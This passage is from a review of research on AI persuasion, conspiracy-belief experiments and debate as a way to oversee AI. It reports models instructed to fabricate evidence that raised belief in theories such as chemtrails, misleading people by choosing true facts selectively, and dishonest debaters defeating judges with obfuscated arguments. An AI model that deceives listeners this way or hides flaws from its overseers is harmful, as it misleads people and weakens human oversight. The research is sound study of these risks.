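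Some of the AI's effect remained at the follow-up, which suggests that at least some listeners had changed their minds rather than just giving the researchers the answer they seemed to want. But one conversation had little lasting influence. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, and it doesn't show what happens to people who talk to a persuasive AI repeatedly.

### Claims, true or false

The experiments scored persuaders on how far they moved listeners towards a position, regardless of whether the position was right or the argument was valid. To find out why the AI moved listeners further, Hackenburg and colleagues looked at claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a speaker makes in one conversation. An automated system extracted the claims and checked them through web searches.

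The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Claim density, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89) across 13 conditions, each representing one type of human or AI persuader. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75% (R² = 0.75).

Counting only the accurate claims made the prediction worse. This suggests that false claims also helped to persuade listeners, because excluding them should have improved the prediction if listeners had ignored them. However, these figures have several limitations.

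With only 13 data points, both R² values are uncertain. If the conditions are treated as independent, the rough 95% confidence intervals are 0.67 to 0.97 for the R² of 0.89 and 0.36 to 0.92 for the R² of 0.75. The two measures are also closely related, because a speaker who makes more claims will usually make a larger number of accurate claims. The difference between the R² values is therefore suggestive at best, although Hackenburg and colleagues also report that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

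The figures are also averages over hundreds of conversations. Individual listeners differ in ways that averages hide, so claim density can't predict with anything near 89% accuracy whether a particular person will change their mind.

The correlation also doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because persuaders who made more claims tended to write longer messages. Restricting the AI in an experiment reduced the effect by 4.2 points, but it changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. When the researchers considered the number of words and claims together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion.

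The coached debaters give reason to doubt that claim density alone explains persuasiveness. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. The debaters must have compensated in some other way, perhaps with better arguments or better choices about what to say.

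Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to the listener, or listeners may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two could be reasonable responses to evidence if the claims are true and relevant. The third is a shortcut that a speaker can exploit by giving many weak arguments.

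Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up", so the two measures shared only 0.25% of their variation. A speaker can be wrong without lying, so the correlation would be imperfect even for attentive listeners. But people also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

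This needn't contradict Mercier and Sperber's view that people are good at evaluating other people's arguments. Someone who hears an argument about a logic puzzle can check it against the puzzle itself. But a listener who hears 37 factual claims in 14 minutes, about one every 23 seconds, can't tell from the reasoning whether they are true.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The link between information and persuasion first appeared in a larger study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The study was designed to find out what makes one AI system more persuasive than another, so it included no human persuaders.

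The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence worked best. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

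About 81% of all the claims were more accurate than inaccurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to lower that share:

- With instructions to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.
- The March 2025 version was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.
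- The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's opinion most. Using it to choose replies made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

False claims could cause the extra persuasion or be a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. It became slightly less persuasive, though the change could have been due to chance. This favours the by-product explanation, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

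Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Among models given the same conversational training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness almost unchanged. But if developers reward a model only for changing minds, it may not stay accurate.

### Blind ratings of the arguments

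*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated the arguments in each debate without knowing which came from the AI. The model won 51.2% of the time, essentially a tie, and its average score placed it sixth out of 21 debaters.

The model generally scored higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality, so its advantage was in presentation rather than substance. The raters' own opinions also tended to shift towards the side they thought had won, so their judgement of the debate was not clearly separate from those opinions.

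De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked questions closer to logic. Five professional annotators judged whether a speaker's reasons were consistent and relevant and made the conclusion more likely, and scored the strength of each argument. They didn't know that some of the speakers were AI systems. In debates between people and AI systems, they rated 51% of the AI systems' arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the people's.

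This is the most direct evidence here that AI can construct stronger arguments than people, but the people weren't professional debaters and there were only 38 such debates. The annotators chose the human as the winner about as often as the AI (39% and 37% of debates). They agreed closely when they rated arguments (a weighted kappa of 0.86) but much less when they chose winners (0.41).

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes another system, DeepDebater, and reports that debate coaches preferred its arguments, evidence and cases. DeepDebater's own developers made this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

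Ratings of argument strength may partly reflect how much the AI says. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the length and speed of the AI's responses in their 2026 study, listeners' ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points out of 100. A shorter case can be weaker because it leaves out good reasons, but it isn't necessarily less logical.

A logical style can also impress people. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* reports that GPT-4 relied heavily on logical reasoning in a 2025 experiment with online debates. This doesn't show that the model's arguments were sound, because unsound arguments can also be worded logically.

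Using models as raters would be cheaper, but they don't yet reproduce human judgements well. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 openly available models on pairs of arguments, asking which was better in logic, in rhetoric and as a contribution to a discussion. The study turned these choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a positive score *s* so that:

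chance that argument A beats argument B = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

An argument with a score of 3 would beat one with a score of 1 three times out of four. The models' rankings correlated moderately at best with the human ones (0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure). In de Wynter and Yuan's debates, AI judges also picked the AI speaker as the winner 62% of the time on average, far more often than the human annotators did.

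### Could listeners end up better informed?

In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI that persuades people by giving them information might benefit them. Many political campaigns already make selective or misleading claims, so a well-informed chatbot could be an improvement. They cite research in which AI used facts to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and a 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

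The benefit depends on how accurate the information is. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Based on the 2025 figures, GPT-4o would make about 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones in a conversation with 25 claims at 62% accuracy. In a conversation with 10 claims at 78% accuracy, it would make about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones. The listener would hear about twice as much accurate information in the first conversation, but more than four times as many falsehoods.

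Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave listeners unable to work out what matters most. Even a list of true claims can mislead if the speaker leaves out everything that favours the other side. These persuaders were told to argue for one position, and the listener had no second speaker to point out what was missing.

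## Arguing people out of, and into, conspiracy beliefs

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of powerful people. Most popular ones are false, so when an AI system changes a believer's mind, researchers can usually tell whether the new belief is more accurate. They rarely could with the policy positions in the persuasion experiments. Believers also tend to have particular evidence in mind, so experiments on conspiracy beliefs can test whether a model can show people the flaws in their own reasoning.

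### Talking believers out of a theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, ran two experiments with 2,190 American conspiracy believers:

1. A participant describes a conspiracy theory they believe and their evidence for it.
2. A model condenses the theory into one sentence, and the participant rates their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who choose 50 or more count as believers.
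3. GPT-4 Turbo receives the participant's evidence and rating, with instructions to argue against the theory. The two exchange three rounds of messages, which takes about eight minutes.
4. The participant rates the sentence again. A control group chats with the model about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

In *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a magazine article about the study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe how the chatbot answers a common argument about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Believers point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel, and conclude that the hijacked planes couldn't have brought down the World Trade Center. The chatbot agrees that jet fuel can't melt steel, but cites the American Institute of Steel Construction, which says that burning jet fuel gets hot enough to cut steel's strength by more than half. That is enough to make such a tower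 collapse.

The believer's argument depends on an unstated assumption, that the steel had to melt before the towers could fall. The chatbot's reply exposes this assumption without disputing the true premise, much as a good answer to an LSAT assumption question would.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The drop was about 20% of the starting level. A 20% drop would take someone from 80 to 64, which is still on the "true" side of the scale. In the first experiment, 27% of believers ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was only about 6 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their understanding of the world.

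The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in their beliefs since the conversation. Even if the 14% who didn't respond had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points. Most of AI's effect on opinions about British policy had faded after five to ten months, but that was over a longer period and on a different subject.

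A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims, taken from example conversations about 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. About two dozen participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of mind-control experiments. The conversations didn't significantly reduce these participants' belief, although the group was too small for a firm conclusion.

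In 2026, *Science*, which published the study, warned readers about errors in it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello, Pennycook and Rand had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They posted corrected data in September 2026. The main analysis now includes 2,044 believers, and the average fall is still about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original paper and may differ slightly from the corrected ones.

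Independent replications are better evidence than a reanalysis by the same authors. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

### Facts, rapport or the label "AI"?

A chatbot might change minds for reasons other than its evidence, such as being polite and patient, writing a lot, or seeming impartial because it is a machine. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their two new experiments had 2,193 participants, all of them conspiracy believers.

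| | Model | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Model uses no evidence or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
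| One tailored message, no conversation | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. Across the conversations, larger drops in belief were also associated with factual argument rather than with rapport or storytelling. The GPT-4 experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so the other features may still contribute slightly.

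Shorter replies worked at least as well as longer ones, with about a third fewer claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, persuaders with a higher claim density changed opinions more. The results may differ because a believer has a limited number of specific arguments, and once a model has answered them, further claims add little.

The experiment can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of logic, because the model had to argue without either. The reply about jet fuel combines a fact about hot steel with the observation that the steel didn't have to melt. It is therefore still unclear how much exposing a fallacy helps beyond supplying a missing fact.

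Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human. A separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased.

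The method also works on other kinds of theory. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied it to theories with a centuries-old history. A model can draw on many published rebuttals of old theories, so in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories about events that had just happened, namely the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the chatbot could still counter the theories when investigators knew little about what had happened. Its instructions included admitting when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion.

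### Talking people into a theory

A model that can argue well against a conspiracy theory may be able to argue just as well for one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rated it between 25 and 75, and was randomly assigned a model that argued for or against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

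One participant was unsure whether the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The conversation went as follows:

1. The participant begins with a confidence of 49%.
2. GPT-4o, with its usual safeguards, endorses the theory and makes up evidence for it. The participant starts with a cautious remark that the spraying seems to affect more than behaviour, and later calls for people to stand up to those in power.
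3. The participant's confidence rises to 99%.
4. The researchers explain that the AI may have used false information. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebuts the false claims and explains that the trails people often see are contrails, the ordinary condensation trails of aircraft.
5. The participant's confidence falls to 10%.

This was an extreme case. The table shows the average changes in belief and how many of the supporting claims were false when the models argued for a theory.

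| | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, true claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference, and the model promoted the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. Claude, Grok and Gemini also usually did as instructed. GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations despite instructions to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

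The correction at the end reversed the effect. In the first experiment, it lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below the starting level. But the correction came immediately, and participants had already learned that the AI had probably misled them, a warning that someone talking to a deceptive chatbot at home doesn't get. The researchers had to correct everyone for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the false beliefs would have lasted two months, as the effects of debunking did.

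### Misleading people with true claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This instruction cut the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy theory by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, but barely changed the effect of its arguments against one.

Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions to promote the theory, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. The figures imply that belief still rose by about 8 points when the model did argue for the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to these failures to follow instructions, but on these figures, weaker persuasion accounts for slightly more than half of it.

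A model can promote a false theory with true claims by choosing which facts to mention and leaving out the context. For example, it could support the chemtrails theory by describing MK Ultra, which was a real secret programme but isn't evidence that anyone is spraying chemicals from aircraft. A fact-checker who assessed each sentence separately would find no errors. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by about 11 points.

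### Does truth have an advantage?

It is an open question whether a speaker arguing for the truth will persuade more people than an equally skilled speaker arguing against it. Human debates rarely settle this, because one speaker is usually more skilled. Here, the same model argued for and against the conspiracy theories with randomly assigned listeners, so the comparison is unusually fair.

The main reason to expect true claims to have an advantage is that they usually have more and better evidence. If people are good at evaluating other people's arguments, as Mercier and Sperber believe, they should notice the difference. Some of the results fit this view. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

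The difference was larger when participants said what they would post on social media. After the models in the fourth experiment argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the models argued for the theory, none of them raised that proportion by more than about 9 points. Participants wrote only mock posts, but they seem to have been more careful about what they would say in public than about what they came to believe.

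On the other hand, a speaker who is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and listeners in the experiments on British policy rarely noticed false claims. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the arguments for a theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 and 3.84 out of 5), perhaps partly because they liked hearing support for an idea they already found plausible.

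With safeguards removed, GPT-4o changed beliefs by an average of 1.5 points more when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0). This rules out a large average advantage for the truth in that experiment. However, about 12% of the model's claims against the theories were also false, so the experiment didn't purely compare truth with falsehood.

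Truth did have an advantage when the model had to stick to accurate claims, because that rule weakened only the case for the theories. The advantage therefore seems to depend more on restricting the speaker than on listeners' ability to recognise falsehoods. Debunking also succeeded in 2024 partly because the researchers asked the model to argue against the theories, most of which were false. A person who changes their mind after talking to a persuasive AI can't treat the change as evidence that the new belief is true.

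Each listener heard only one side before giving the second rating. This resembles consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The experiments came closest to presenting both sides when listeners received the correction, and the true side won. But the correction always came last, after a warning that the other side had probably lied.

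## AI debates before a judge

A listener who hears only one side can't easily tell what the speaker has left out or made up. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one, so a system can improve its chance of winning by pointing out the other's errors. AI safety researchers are interested in debate mainly as a way to supervise systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Someone who couldn't check a model's answer without help might still be able to follow two models' argument about it.

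### The proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the basic game:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes both to win as often as possible.

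The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty should be the best way to win. Under the proposal, the systems choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Most experiments have instead assigned one debater the wrong answer.

A debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's claims. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems seemed to benefit from making dozens of claims, true or false. Under this rule, every false claim would give the opponent another chance to win.

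Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. A model has written a large change to a program, and an expert would need a long time to check all of it. A second model reviews the change instead:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function step by step and defends the value.
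3. The reviewer disputes a single step, in which the function relies on a library, a collection of ready-made code.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.

The judge now only has to look up which version is in use. If the author is right, the judge has some reason to trust the rest of the code too, because the reviewer presumably attacked the weakest point it could find. That inference works only if the reviewer is good at finding flaws.

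### What a limited judge could decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to estimate how far debate could widen the range of questions a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

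- Without help, the judge can answer the questions in a class called P, those that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- With one adviser, the judge can answer the questions in NP. These are questions for which every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check, even if the judge could never have found it.
- With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can answer the questions in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

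If H is the judge's checking procedure and *q* is the question, a single adviser with no opponent wins by finding a statement *x* that makes H(*q*, *x*) true. In a two-statement debate, the first debater needs an *x* that makes H(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every reply *y* the opponent could make. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", and a polynomial number of statements is enough to decide any problem in PSPACE.

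Counting prime numbers shows why the second debater matters. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until the range contains only one number.

| Disputed range | Alice's claim | How she splits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 up to 50, 11 above |
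| 51–100 | 11 | 6 up to 75, 5 above |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 up to 88, 3 above |
| 89–100 | 3 | 1 up to 94, 2 above |
| 95–100 | 2 | 2 up to 97, 0 above |
| 95–97 | 2 | 1 up to 96, 1 above |
| 95–96 | 1 | 95 is prime, 96 is not |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up, then tests 95. It equals 5 × 19, so it isn't prime and Alice loses. If she had put the extra prime elsewhere, her numbers would still have had to add up, so Bob could have traced the error to another number. For primes up to a billion, the same procedure would take about 30 splits. A single adviser could also state the total, but the judge would have no quick way to check it.

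This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move, and that the judge applies the checking procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. They also worry that human judges' belief bias could make debate fail, because a judge who already believes a false statement may not listen to the rebuttal.

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images instead of language. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different labels by revealing pixels to a judge program. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to its label in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, whereas a debater using words can invent a source.

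### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, a 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano reported a more basic problem, which they found when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct what Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, so it must be the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the claim in two:

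1. No number below X divides it.
2. No number from X upwards divides it, apart from itself.

At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factors are, and nobody has solved the problem of finding them. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can split the next claim in the same way. The debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

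The honest debater could respond that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct proof, and the judge may be unable to tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a real judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy. They found the dishonest physics arguments much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

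Obfuscated arguments are consistent with the PSPACE result, since a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factors. But Barnes and Christiano concluded that with real debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions the debaters have enough computing power to verify. This excludes many things experts know from experience but can't break down into steps a layperson could check.

### Putting odds on each step

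One solution is to make the debaters write out their whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes such a game, in which the side arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computing time. But according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, writing out the whole argument gives up the advantage of examining only one small part of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to keep that advantage. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim for the debate to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong.

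Suppose Alice divides the possible smaller factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one range does, but all ten seem equally likely to him, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range and bets that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

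expected gain = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice can't gain by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself. Bob can also maintain that the overall answer is false, because his estimates imply that one of the ten claims is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can match Alice, on average, using a comparable amount of computation.

However, Bob can also raise doubts about a correct argument, so to win honestly, Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any small group of claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. It requires that if each claim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

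They give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. A proof with 100 steps that all have to be correct has a ρ of 100, so a 5% chance of error in each step could make its conclusion worthless.

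If every argument for a true answer is fragile in this way, Alice loses despite being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because rejecting a good argument is safer than approving a bad one. The main theorem in an earlier version of their paper had an error in its definition of stability, which three of them later found and fixed. The corrected theorem shows that the game works under its assumptions, but not that real models or human judges would meet them.

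### The first experiments with readers

The early tests with language mostly used questions about long stories. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer such questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. In their tests, the debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues obtained similar results in 2024 with language models as debaters, and found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

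In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges of stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages to a judge who couldn't read the story, rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

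### Debates about COVID-19

These experiments used questions on which the judges had no strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead chose judges for their opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Research papers provided the correct answers.

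Each judge first rated a claim true or false. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. Each format had 448 sessions.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
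| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The 15.2% that the paper's abstract gives for mainstream judges is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

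Consultancy did the most harm in the 140 sessions where the consultant argued for a false answer and the judge had started with the right one. The judge kept the right answer in only 49.3% of them. Correct consultants were still more persuasive, changing the judge's mind in 74.7% of the 83 sessions in which the judge had started out wrong. A judge who trusted every consultant would have been right about half the time, because the consultants argued for the right answer about half the time.

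Depending on their initial confidence, judges abandoned a correct answer 12% to 20% of the time in debates, compared with 27% to 41% in consultancy. One would expect this if the second speaker helps mainly by challenging false claims that would otherwise go unanswered.

### Advisers who are usually right

Consultancy is a weak baseline, because few people would use an assistant that was wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic assistant in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 people that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and gave them difficult questions on which its accuracy was 75%. Some participants just chatted with the model. Others first read its arguments for both possible answers.

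Reading both sides helped when the model's own answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage. A participant who accepted every one of the model's answers would have scored 75%, so an oversight method is useful only if it helps people catch the model's mistakes without leading them to reject its correct answers.

In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues regard confirmation bias as a risk whenever judges expect the model to be right.

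### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest recent set of experiments with human judges. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, so each result comes from only a fraction of them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well.

One of these was supersonic passenger flight. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research. The first answer is correct, but anyone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed would probably choose the second. About half the participants in each experiment started with a false general belief of this kind. Participants picked an answer, read a debate with three short turns per side, and picked again.

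Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is close to the 50% that guessing would produce. The percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers at first and 53 at the end. The 95% confidence interval for the final score would then be roughly 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. The debate group also had an unusually low starting score, compared with about 50% in the other experiments. A group that starts low by bad luck will tend to improve on a second try even without a debate. The debate group's final score was 8.9 points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that could easily arise by chance between groups this small.

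Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate would do better on a related question. After the debate about policy in the 1970s, for example, the question might be about a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000. Accuracy on the related questions was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the later score wasn't significantly different from guessing.

The researchers nonetheless conclude that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% on the original questions. But the confidence interval for the difference between those two scores runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with either full transfer or none.

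The judges' confidence was more informative. Carro and colleagues combined the results of the debate experiment with those of another in which people read the same kind of debate before discussing it in a group. Immediately after reading, 61.3% of all these judges were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A supervisor could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

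### Models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like models to judge instead. Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debate to several models. The table shows the results when the researchers hadn't told the models to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
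| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |

GPT-5.2 improved. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, but its decline isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. Gemma, a very small model, fell to about the level of guessing, which shows that a judge can abandon a right answer after hearing both sides.

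All five of the larger models gave more correct answers than people did, both before and after the debate, although the paper's title contrasts people, who improved, with models, which mostly didn't. The relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could add little. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions that a model can't already answer, which are the ones for which developers need debate.

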